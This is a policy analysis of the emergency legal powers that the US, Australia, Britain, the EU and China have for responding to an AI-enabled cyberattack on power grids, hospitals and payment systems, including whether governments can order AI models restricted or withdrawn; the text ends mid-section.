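How much the risk increases depends on the major questions doctrine, which divided the majority. Under this doctrine, the executive needs clear permission from Congress before it uses a power of great economic or political significance. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes. But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, so it does not bind lower courts, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result from the ordinary meaning of the statute's words.

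The timing of the case may be as important as its reasoning. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but left them in force during the appeals, so the first ones lasted about a year. An order to a power company might last two weeks, so unless a judge acted at once, it would end before any court decided whether it was lawful.

### Disaster relief

The Stafford Act, which governs federal help after hurricanes and floods, allows the president to declare either an "emergency" or a "major disaster". An emergency is any occasion when the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property or avert a catastrophe. A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An attack that left two regions without electricity would fit the definition of an emergency, but it would be a major disaster only if it also caused a fire, flood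 or explosion, for example by blowing up a gas plant or opening the gates of a dam.

In 1962 the government could declare a major disaster over a barge carrying chlorine, but Congress narrowed the definition in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Whether an event counts as an emergency or a major disaster affects how much federal money is available. Spending on an emergency is limited to $5 million unless the president finds that lives or property are still at immediate risk and reports to Congress. The larger programmes for permanently rebuilding public facilities are available only for major disasters.

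Presidents have declared emergencies over blackouts before. Most of the 380 emergency declarations between 1974 and 2016 were for winter storms and hurricanes, but some were for power outages (Good Authority's *Trump declared two different kinds of emergencies for covid 19*). President Bush declared emergencies in several states after the August 2003 blackout, to which a software fault had contributed. A president might also interpret the narrower category of "major disaster" broadly. President Trump approved major disaster declarations for every state during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the definition does not mention disease.

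A governor normally has to ask for the declaration. The president can act alone if the federal government has primary responsibility for the problem, as presidents did after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995 and the attack on the Pentagon in 2001. It is uncertain whether an attack on privately owned substations would qualify, though the case would be stronger if a foreign state were behind it.

Under either declaration, the president can order federal agencies to help but cannot give orders to private companies. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could pay for shelters, for example, and the Army Corps of Engineers could install generators at hospitals. Public and many non-profit hospitals and power companies can claim FEMA's repair grants, but for-profit ones generally cannot.

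If a Stafford Act declaration is in place and the health secretary also declares a public health emergency, the secretary can waive some of the conditions that hospitals must normally meet to be paid by Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. A hospital without its electronic records could then move patients or treat them in a temporary building without losing payment for their care. ASPR's *Related to Disasters and Emergencies*, a guide from the health department's preparedness office, says that a declaration under the National Emergencies Act can take the place of the Stafford Act declaration. A public health emergency lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

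### Communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close radio stations, remove their equipment or have a federal department run them, as long as the government compensates the owners. To use these powers, the president only has to proclaim a public disaster or another national emergency. The section covers any device that emits electromagnetic radiation, which today could include mobile phone masts and Wi-Fi routers.

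The president can use the power over wire communications only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added this power in 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. Lawyers disagree about how far it applies to the internet. The act defines wire communication broadly enough to include cables and the equipment attached to them, but Congress did not have data centres in mind in 1942, and no court has settled the question. Under the approach Roberts took in the tariff case, a president would need clearer statutory language to shut down a large part of the internet.

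Closing networks would probably do more harm than good in the scenario. Engineers need working connections to restore substations, and the attackers may already have planted software that runs without further instructions. Priority repair is a much milder and more useful measure. Federal Communications Commission rules require telephone companies to repair the lines of certain customers first, and hospitals and power companies can sign up in advance.

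### Orders to the electricity grid

Congress wrote one emergency power with a cyberattack in mind. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, added in 2015, covers a "grid security emergency", which can be a malicious electronic act, an electromagnetic pulse, a severe solar storm or a physical attack that threatens the reliable operation of critical electrical equipment. An imminent danger also qualifies, so the government can act before the power goes out.

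Once the president makes a written finding, the energy secretary can order, without notice or a hearing, whatever emergency measures the secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid. An order can go to any owner, operator or user of critical equipment, and to the body that sets the industry's reliability standards. The secretary might tell a power station to keep running, isolate an infected control centre, or make one region reduce its demand to keep another stable. Companies that comply at great expense can ask federal regulators for a way to recover the cost.

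The power covers the bulk power system, meaning large power stations and high-voltage lines, but mostly leaves out the local wires that carry electricity to homes, shops and hospitals, which states regulate. There is an exception for equipment that supplies designated defence sites, so the energy secretary might be able to give orders about the local wires that supply a military base but not those that supply a city hospital.

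Section 202(c) of the same act is older and easier to use. The energy secretary can find that an electricity shortage or another emergency exists and order companies to generate, deliver or exchange power, without a presidential finding or proof of an attack. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has used this power repeatedly to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates. Its lawyers therefore have recent practice with such orders, whereas no energy secretary is known to have issued one under section 215A.

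### Priority orders for equipment and experts

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and fulfil them before their other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Deliberately refusing is a crime. The act's definition of national defense includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so the government can use this power without a war or a declared emergency.

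After an attack on the grid, the government could use priority orders to obtain transformers and other heavy equipment. It could also use them to obtain expert help. Few companies can expel a skilled intruder from a large network, and the victims of an attack will all be calling the same ones. A priority order could require such a company to help hospitals before department stores. It could not force any individual engineer to work, because the act excludes employment contracts.

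The Defense Production Act treats energy as a strategic and critical material, according to testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025). In January 2001, Presidents Clinton and Bush used the act to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a Californian utility close to bankruptcy. In September 2026, President Trump allowed the departments of Energy and the Interior to use some of the act's energy powers independently of each other (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments*, 2026). That could speed up a response, but the two departments could also place competing orders with the same manufacturer.

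Even when everyone obeys it, a priority order only changes who gets a transformer first. A large transformer can take years to build, so the order is useful only if a suitable one already exists or is nearly finished. The act originally let the government requisition property as well, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

The remaining powers could soon expire too. Most of the act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December as part of a temporary funding law, which the president signed on 2 September, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026). A separate House bill would extend the act for five years. If Congress passes neither that bill nor another short extension, the government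 would not be able to issue priority orders under the act in response to an attack on 14 December.

The Defense Production Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. A few of its provisions have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, and one of them lets competing companies make approved agreements to work together. These agreements are voluntary, so three transformer makers might agree to share parts, but the government could not use this provision to make a fourth join them.

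### The "significant incident" declaration

Since 2021 the homeland security secretary has been able to declare a "significant incident" after consulting the national cyber director. The secretary must find that a cyber incident is likely to cause demonstrable harm to the economy, national security or public health and safety, and that available resources are probably not enough. If an incident appears imminent, the secretary can declare it before the damage occurs.

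The declaration puts CISA in charge of coordinating how agencies help victims protect and repair their systems, and makes the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund available. CISA can use the fund to send technical teams, analyse malicious software or pay for replacement equipment such as computers. Private companies, including for-profit hospitals, are eligible as well as state and local governments, which makes the fund more flexible than FEMA's grants.

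Congress gave the fund only $100 million, at $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026. Split evenly among 500 damaged organisations, that would be $200,000 each, which might pay for a few weeks of expert help at a small hospital but would not rebuild a large hospital's systems. The law does not let the secretary order a victim to accept help, and it is due to expire in November 2028.

### Orders that need no emergency

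CISA can issue an emergency directive as soon as it knows of a serious threat to federal civilian computers. In December 2020, after Russian hackers hid malicious code in network software made by SolarWinds, CISA told agencies to disconnect the affected products immediately. No statute lets it send the same order to a hospital or a bank. Since 2021, CISA has been able to subpoena internet providers to learn who owns a vulnerable device on a critical network. It can then warn the owner, who is not required to act.

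The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue directives to private transport companies, including pipeline operators, without the usual public consultation if its administrator decides that transport security requires immediate action. It used this power after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. It required pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, a limit it later extended to 24, and a second directive required specific protective measures. The agency later issued similar rules for railways and aviation.

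Regulators can issue directives like these quickly when they already have the authority, but that authority varies by sector. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, has had trouble requiring water systems to take precautions against cyberattacks. In March 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and two water associations sued, a federal appeals court suspended the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October. The Safe Drinking Water Act does let the EPA order protective measures when an attack is imminent, if the attack threatens to disrupt safe drinking water and endanger health and state and local authorities have not done enough.

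The government has even less power to give hospitals direct orders. The health department can penalise them for failing to protect patient data, and hospitals that take Medicare patients must have emergency plans. Neither rule lets an official order a hospital to disconnect its network.

### Removing malware from private computers

The government can change what is on a private machine without the owner's agreement if it gets a warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Since the Supreme Court amended the rule in 2016, a single judge can issue a warrant for remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. Before the change, investigators might have needed a separate warrant in each district. The FBI must show the judge probable cause to believe it will find evidence of a crime or property used to commit one.

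In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to remove web shells, small programs that let an intruder return, from hundreds of American servers running Microsoft Exchange. In January 2025 it announced that it had deleted a Chinese espionage tool called PlugX from about 4,200 computers. It did this remotely by sending the malware's own deletion command.

Such operations are narrow. In 2021 the FBI removed the web shells but did not fix the flaw the attackers had used to get in or look for other malware. In the winter of 2023–24 it cleared Chinese malware from hundreds of home and office routers, but restarting a router could leave it open to infection again. The method also works best when one command removes the same program from every computer. If an AI model wrote slightly different malware for each victim, the FBI might need many removal tools, and it would have to test each one to avoid crashing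 a hospital's systems.

### Governors and state legislatures

States have broader emergency powers than the federal government in some respects, because they do not need the U.S. Constitution to grant them each power. Most governors can suspend state rules, move state employees and equipment, and call out the National Guard, and in many states they can take private property if they pay for it. Governors have used emergency powers in response to cyberattacks. Colorado's governor declared an emergency in 2018 after ransomware hit the transport department, Louisiana's did so in 2019 after attacks on schools, and Minnesota's sent National Guard specialists to help St Paul in July 2025.

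State authorities also regulate the local power lines that section 215A mostly leaves out, so the governor and the energy secretary would need to work together on any complete plan for restoring electricity. A governor's orders apply only within the state, but a regional grid may cover a dozen states. The states have a compact for lending one another staff and equipment, but using it is voluntary.

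After the COVID-19 pandemic, many state legislatures limited how long a governor can keep an emergency in force without their approval. Thirty-five state constitutions also have a clause, mostly from the Cold War, that allows the legislature to keep the government working after a catastrophe. Legislatures have rarely used these clauses and courts have barely interpreted them, so it is unclear whether they would cover a cyberattack, particularly where the wording refers to an enemy attack.

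### Which powers would help on Monday?

In the opening scenario, section 202(c) is the fastest way to get electricity flowing. The energy secretary can use it to order neighbouring companies to supply power immediately, even though nobody knows at noon whether an attack caused the substations to fail. If evidence of an attack arrives later in the day, the president can declare a grid security emergency. The secretary can then give broader orders under section 215A, such as one to isolate a control centre that the intruders still have access to. State governments handle the local lines.

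The government can use these orders to direct where power goes, but they don't restore control of the substations. If the attackers have locked operators out of their computers, engineers may have to drive to each site and work the switches by hand. An order cannot increase the number of engineers, but it can require a company to share the ones it has if the Defense Production Act is still in force and the work fits into a federal contract.

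For hospitals, the most useful step is probably to declare a Stafford Act emergency together with a public health emergency. FEMA can then arrange generators, and the health secretary can relax payment rules so that hospitals can transfer patients without risking their income. A significant incident declaration would make money available for technicians. If the same malware is on computers in hundreds of hospitals, the FBI could ask a judge for permission to remove it. None of these powers restores patient records, so recovering them depends on whether each hospital kept backups that the attackers could not reach.

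The government can do less for the shops that cannot take cards. Bank regulators can examine banks and many of their suppliers and order them to correct unsafe practices, but they cannot operate a payment network. The government would mostly have to wait for the card companies to repair their systems and, in the meantime, help banks supply more cash.

Some of the other powers would not apply to anyone in the scenario at first. A CISA emergency directive is among the quickest orders on the list, but it applies only to federal agencies, and none of Monday's victims is one. A TSA directive would not apply either, because none of the victims runs a pipeline, a railway or an airline. Economic sanctions cannot be imposed until investigators have identified the attackers. If all five turn out to be Americans with no foreign backer, sanctions cannot be imposed under the current cyber emergency at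 all.

### Where the law runs out

Federal authority over private companies depends less on how much danger an attack creates than on which industry it hits, and an AI-enabled attack could hit several industries at once. In the electricity industry, the energy secretary can give detailed orders within hours. Writing for CSIS, Faulhaber said that private companies do not have to cooperate with the government apart from "a few cases" of regulation, contracts and emergency powers. That is about right for hospitals and card networks, but it understates the government's authority over the electricity industry.

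Some of the triggers also depend on facts that officials may not have in time. Section 215A requires a malicious act or an imminent danger of one, unless the cause is a solar storm. The sanctions law requires a foreign threat. During the outages of November 2026, officials were still working out whether they were under attack. The Stafford Act and section 202(c) are easier to use in the first hours because their triggers depend on an event's consequences, and a new law for cyber emergencies could do the same.

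Another weakness is that Section 215A and the significant incident declaration appear never to have been used, so nobody knows how long the paperwork would take or whether companies would challenge an order. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends preparing plans for AI emergencies so that officials can act faster. The Department of Energy could draft several standard grid orders now and ask power companies which ones would damage their equipment.

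Congress could go further and let CISA order any critical infrastructure company to take urgent protective steps. This would close the gap for hospitals, and the TSA's directives are evidence that such orders can work. But officials in Washington, unlike a hospital's engineers, usually don't know which machines keep patients alive. An order to disconnect a network could stop an intruder but also cut off the laboratory that sends blood results to the operating theatre. A sensible law would let the hospital propose another way to achieve the same protection, and would make each order expire after a few days.

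Congress wrote none of these laws to deal with a hosted AI model that attackers are still using. The energy secretary can order a power station to stay on, but section 215A does not clearly allow an order to the company whose model attackers are using to shut the station down. The government has used export controls and the Defense Production Act on AI developers for other purposes, but this does not establish that those laws, or any others, would let it restrict a model during an attack.

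## What powers do other governments have?

Australia, Britain and China have emergency laws that cover many industries, so officials can use the same law for power stations and hospitals. The European Union (EU) has almost no authority to command companies in a crisis and mostly sends help instead.

| Law | Trigger | Possible orders | Time limit | Review | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Serious incident that no other law can deal with | Hand over information, act or stop acting, let the state's cyber agency in | 20 days, renewable | Parliament's intelligence committee; limited court review | None known |
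| Britain: Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Almost anything an act of Parliament could require | 30 days, replaceable | Both Houses must approve within seven days; courts | None |
| Britain: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Actual or threatened compromise of a system that puts national security at risk | Do, or stop doing, a specified thing | No fixed limit | Reports to Parliament, without secret details | None |
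| EU: Cyber Solidarity Act | A member state asks for help with a serious cyber incident | None | None needed | The EU's cybersecurity agency can review major incidents | Little public record |
| China: Emergency Response Law | Natural disaster, accident, epidemic or security incident | Requisition equipment, direct production, control supplies | Until the authorities judge the danger over | Government reports to the legislature | Many disasters and epidemics; no known AI emergency |

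### Australia's three steps

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers eleven sectors, including energy, health care, finance, water and data storage. Parliament added emergency powers to the Act in 2021. Before using them, the home affairs minister must find that an incident seriously threatens the country's stability, defence or national security, and that no other federal or state law offers a practical and effective response. The minister can then authorise three steps.

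The first power is to demand information. For example, the head of the Home Affairs Department could require a power company to hand over records of every account that logged in to its control centre over the weekend. The second is to order a company to act, such as by closing a remote connection or installing a fix. The minister can authorise such an order only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and an employee who disobeys the order can go to prison for up to two years.

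In the third step, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber agency, works on the company's systems itself. It can copy, change or delete data and install software. The minister must first find that an order to the company would not be effective, and the prime minister and defence minister must agree. The act does not allow the government to use any of the steps to hack the attackers.

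Intervention is a last resort partly because the agency's staff do not know the company's network. They would need its engineers to tell them, for example, which server runs the turbine alarms, and an unwilling company would probably not help much. Microsoft and several technology industry groups objected to the power in 2021, arguing that companies understand their own systems best and that outside intervention could make an incident worse. The threat of intervention may still be useful because it gives companies that want to keep the government out of their networks a reason to cooperate earlier.

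Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another. Companies cannot use the ordinary statute for challenging government decisions, but they can ask the High Court to rule that the minister acted outside the law. An independent inspector-general oversees the Signals Directorate.

Parliament widened the first two steps in 2024 to cover serious incidents of any kind, so officials no longer have to show that a cyberattack caused a blackout before demanding information or action. The third step still requires a cyber incident.

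The act is less clear about AI companies. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, points out that the act does not treat the computing behind frontier models as a distinct source of risk. The article also argues that Australia's cyber crisis plan does not suit AI incidents in general, because a model can coach someone in making a biological weapon without breaching any computer system. This objection is fair for biological weapons and loss of control, but it matters much less for an attack on hospitals and the grid, which is a cyber incident whatever tools the attackers used.

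### Britain's emergency regulations

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers wider powers than Australia's law. Part 2 of the act applies when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption to health services and to supplies of money or energy, all of which occur in the opening scenario. The government can then make emergency regulations that do anything an act of Parliament could do, such as confiscating property or banning travel. It could order a private hospital to take patients from a public one, or require a supplier to send its engineers to a substation.

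The regulations must be urgently needed, and ministers must conclude that existing law would be too slow or not effective enough. The regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act. They expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. The government must present them to Parliament as soon as it can, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Courts can strike them down.

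No government has used Part 2. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers instead relied on existing public health law and a new act that Parliament passed within a week. A sudden blackout would leave less time to pass a new act. Lawyers would have to write regulations for power companies that day, with no experience of which orders the companies could carry out.

The act also does little about an intruder who has not yet done any damage. In February 2024 the United States announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport operators, possibly to prepare for later sabotage. The UK government concedes in a policy paper that it would have no legal power to direct the affected organisations if something similar happened in Britain. Ministers could make emergency regulations only once they thought serious damage was about to occur.

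### Britain's national security directions

The UK government wants to close this gap with the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which it introduced in Parliament in November 2025. Clause 43 of the original text would let a minister give a direction when a compromise of an important computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could require a company to disable equipment, stop using a service, change how it runs its network or hire an approved expert.

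The minister could also release the company from other regulatory duties that conflict with the direction. A power company might otherwise hesitate to disconnect a system that its regulator requires it to keep running. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or, once ministers have made rules for calculating turnover, 10% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. Fines for continuing to disobey could reach £100,000 a day.

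A company under a direction would need written approval before bringing in an outside security expert to help it comply, which could slow down a response. The approval requirement might stop a hostile state's contractor from getting access, but a hospital under attack would probably want its usual security firm to start immediately. Ministers could rely on a list of experts that GCHQ publishes, but that would help only if it already included the firms that hospitals and power companies use.

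Existing cyber regulations cover energy, transport, health, water and digital infrastructure, but not banks, which have their own regulators. The bill would apply to the same sectors and add data centres, medium-sized and large companies that run other organisations' IT, and companies that control large amounts of electricity use through smart appliances.

In August 2026 the UK government proposed 64 amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a memorandum to a Lords committee, explains that ministers could bring any organisation whose activity is essential to the economy or daily life under the bill's rules, along with its critical suppliers. That could include a card payment company. Parliament would normally have to approve the change first, but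 in an urgent case it could take effect before the vote.

Most of the amendments concern suppliers. They would let a minister order an organisation to stop buying from a particular technology company, limit its use of that company's products or remove equipment already installed. The power is modelled on a 2021 law that Britain used to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks. Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that, under the new version, ministers would not have to publicly designate the supplier as a risk or send it a copy of the order. They would have to announce who had received an order but not which supplier it concerned, and they could withhold details on national security or commercial grounds.

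The supplier power is mainly for prevention. The department does not plan to use it before setting time limits for its own investigations, and removing a supplier's equipment from a power network could take years. The next section covers whether either kind of direction could restrict an AI model.

Secrecy is a more serious problem in an emergency. Ministers could forbid a company from disclosing a clause 43 direction. This could stop attackers from learning that investigators had found them, but it could also stop a hospital from warning other users of the same vulnerable product. The NCSC would have to pass on the warning without revealing where it came from.

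Parliament also needs to know how ministers use the power. On 10 February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked whether some part of Parliament could examine directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister said yes. Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records. The August amendments would require an annual report on the number of supplier directions and the sectors affected, but this information would not show whether the directions were sensible.

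The bill would also require organisations to send a first notice within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both the regulators and the NCSC would get these reports, so the NCSC could compare a hospital's report with a power company's. The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

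### The European Union sends help

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. If attackers took over a German company's control centre, no official in Brussels could order the company to disconnect it. Instead, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires member states to give their own regulators the power to inspect companies and issue binding instructions. It covers energy, transport, banking, health and several other sectors. Member states had to write the directive into their laws by October 2024, but 19 of the 27 had not fully done so by May 2025.

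The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a reserve of private security companies that the EU pays in advance. A hospital must ask for help through its national authority, which sends a request to the EU. The EU should answer within 48 hours. If it agrees, one of the companies helps the hospital remove the intruder and restore its systems. When there are few emergencies, the money can pay for security tests instead.

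The main advantage is that nobody has to negotiate a contract during the attack. But the EU's cybersecurity agency received only €36 million to run the reserve for three years, or about €440,000 a year for each member state. The 48-hour limit applies only to the EU's answer, and the experts might arrive later. The surgeons in the opening scenario, who lost access to patient records on Monday morning, could therefore wait more than two days for help.

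In June 2025, EU governments also adopted a plan for cyber crises, known as the Cyber Blueprint. Under the plan, national technical teams share details of an attack, such as the malicious code they have found. A network called EU-CyCLONe brings together the officials who manage cyber crises in each country and gives ministers a shared assessment of the damage. Ministers then deal with political questions in the Council of the EU, including whether to impose sanctions. The plan is a recommendation, so it gives nobody new legal authority, but it sets out in advance who should contact whom. This is useful when malware used in one country appears in another the next day.

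### China's plan and its gaps

China's Emergency Response Law covers four phases: reducing risks and planning, monitoring and issuing warnings, responding and rescuing people, and rebuilding. In the response phase, governments can requisition equipment and order factories to produce emergency supplies. In some kinds of emergency, they can also control supplies of electricity, fuel and water in the affected area. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict communications in a region during a major security incident, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet.

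China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). The Strategist describes China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That seems generous, since the listing does not specify whom a grid operator should call or give officials any new power.

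TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued more detailed but non-binding guidance in September 2025. The guidance sorts incidents involving generative AI, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, and it sets out what they should do in each of the four phases.

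Zhang and colleagues think the existing rules are a good foundation but mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. A company must check a model for 31 kinds of risk before offering it to the public, but these checks include no set of tests for catastrophic abilities. The paper proposes adding such tests and requiring each developer to have a frontier safety policy, which specifies in advance the safeguards the developer will use once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability.

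Voluntary promises have not filled the gap. Three Chinese companies promised at a 2024 international summit in Seoul to publish such policies, but none had done so, according to the paper. Western companies broke the promise too. The paper also cites a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of their risk tests.

The paper's proposal mainly addresses the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and they acknowledge that response and recovery need other measures. They suggest that developers cut off access to a dangerous model, bring in experts the government has vetted beforehand, and rehearse with the authorities. None of this would help much against attackers using a model they had already downloaded.

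China's government can also act without declaring an emergency, because it owns or controls many of the organisations involved. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies because of worries about data security. Two state-owned companies run nearly all of the country's electricity grid, so officials could probably instruct their managers just as quickly during an attack.

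### How the laws compare with America's

Australia's law would be the most useful addition to the American powers. It covers payments, large hospitals and electricity, including the local power lines that section 215A of the US Federal Power Act mostly leaves out. Its first two steps, like the American section 202(c), do not require proof of an attack. But the Australian minister must first rule out every other law, while the US energy secretary can order power from a neighbouring company straight away. Unlike the Stafford Act and CISA's response fund, Australia's three steps provide no money for victims.

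Britain's emergency regulations could deal with all the victims in the scenario together, and they have a stronger democratic check than an American national emergency. They end unless Parliament approves them, while Congress has to pass a resolution to end a president's emergency and may need to override a veto. The main danger of the British power is its breadth, because a government with a large majority could probably get a bad regulation approved. American officials have more practice with narrower powers, particularly grid orders.

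The British bill would let ministers use directions to act against a hidden intruder in a hospital network before anyone lost service. No American agency has an equivalent power over hospitals. However, the bill's secrecy provisions would make mistakes harder to find, and clause 43 does not require a direction to have an end date. The 90-day limit on the TSA's directives is a better safeguard.

The EU has paid for its responders in advance, while CISA's main recovery fund becomes available only after a "significant incident" declaration. But the EU has no equivalent of the US energy secretary's power to order one company to send electricity to another. It depends on its 27 member governments using their own laws, some of which may be much stronger than others.

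China can probably give orders faster than any of the others. Since November 2025, its critical infrastructure operators have had to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, while CIRCIA would allow 72 hours. But a short deadline does not guarantee honest reports. China built a rapid reporting system for infectious diseases after the 2003 SARS outbreak, yet officials in Wuhan still withheld information about COVID-19 in its first weeks. A local official who expects to be punished for bad news has a reason to call an attack a technical fault, and China has no independent legislature or free press to expose the false report.

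### How countries help one another

When an attack is more than a country's own experts can handle, its government usually asks another government for help. The other government decides what it can spare, and the affected government stays in charge. After Iranian hackers attacked Albania's government systems in 2022, for example, the United States sent specialists to help investigate and look for other intruders. Several governments also helped Costa Rica that year, as a later section describes.

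Visiting experts need legal permission as well as an invitation. A government can give a foreign team access to its own computers, but a private hospital may have to agree before the team examines a network that holds patient records. The two countries also have to settle who pays, who is liable if a repair fails and whether the visitors can take copies of the malware home. They can save days by agreeing on these points before an attack.

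The EU has gone furthest in writing mutual aid between countries into law. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, it can help pay for one member state to send technical experts to another. A 2019 regulation requires member states to help one another in an electricity crisis where technically possible, in return for fair compensation. The EU can also arrange generators for hospitals through its Civil Protection Mechanism, which countries outside the EU can ask for help.

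Military alliances do not guarantee practical help. NATO has said that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, under which an attack on one ally counts as an attack on all, but each ally chooses how to respond. An ally might send engineers, impose sanctions or offer only public support. The alliance would also first have to decide that the incident was an attack, which could take longer than restoring power after an outage.

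Sharing information is usually quicker than sending people. If Britain identifies the stolen password or faulty product that let the attackers in, other countries can check their own networks the same day. But the British bill would limit such sharing to the Five Eyes countries, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. That would exclude Japan, though its companies may use the same software.

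Many countries have not prepared for this kind of cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30%, so seven at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The report also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. Some governments may have secret arrangements that the report missed, but these would be of little use to a foreign hospital that does not know whom to contact.

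Mutual aid works best when only one country is in trouble. If attackers used many copies of an AI model against several countries at once, each government would want to keep its own experts at home, and the private companies in the EU's reserve would also have regular customers asking for help. Governments could agree beforehand on which victims to help first, such as hospitals without power before companies that have lost only their email. Each government would still need enough people at home to get through the first few days without help.

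## Can a government order an AI model restricted or shut down?

Suppose investigators learn on Monday afternoon that the five attackers are using a hosted model. The developer could close their accounts within minutes, and it would probably do so if the government asked. Officials need the power to order this in case the developer refuses, disagrees about the danger or moves too slowly. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The EU has a power designed for AI models, but it is slower to use. British ministers have opposed proposals to let them shut models down.

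### What an order could require

The narrowest order would require the developer to ban an account. A ban works immediately, but the attackers can open another account or buy access from an illegal reseller. The government could also order more monitoring, such as a search for other customers who sent similar requests. It could order the developer to limit a capability, for example by making the model refuse to write exploits for anyone whose identity the developer has not checked. Withdrawing the model would stop everyone from using it. Closing a data centre where the model runs would also shut down everything else running there.

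How much each order achieves depends on how the attackers got the model.

| Order | Hosted model | Stolen model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Cuts off known attackers until they find another way in | No effect | Works only if they rent access from a hosting company |
| Add monitoring | Can reveal other accounts and preserve evidence | No effect | Works only at a hosting company |
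| Limit a capability | Hinders attackers and some defenders | No effect | Users can remove the limit |
| Withdraw the model | Stops everyone's use | No effect on the thieves' copy | Removes the official download but not existing copies |
| Close a data centre | Interrupts the service, which may move elsewhere | Works if investigators find where the copy runs | Stops one host |

None of these orders would undo what the attackers have done. Without the model, stolen passwords still work and malware on a hospital's computers can keep running. In the scenario, an order would have helped most during the weeks when the software was still searching the victims' networks. By Monday it could only slow the attackers' next moves, for instance by making them write new malware by hand after engineers remove the first version.

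Closing a data centre is the crudest option. Developers run popular models in several places and also sell access through cloud companies, so closing one building may just move the traffic to another. The closure could also cut off access to other data stored there, such as the records of a hospital that the attack had not affected.

If the model is stolen or open-weight, its developer cannot switch off the attackers' copy, so it would be more useful to order whoever supplies the attackers' computers to cut off access. The most capable models need many expensive chips, which a group of five would probably rent from a cloud company. That company could turn off the machines without knowing which model was on them. But investigators would first have to trace the attack to the right company, and attackers who used a smaller model might need only a few machines of their own.

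### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI. Section 3 requires the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and then design a framework around it, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify, and can give the government access to it up to 30 days before release.

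The scheme was supposed to be voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this clause as the most important.

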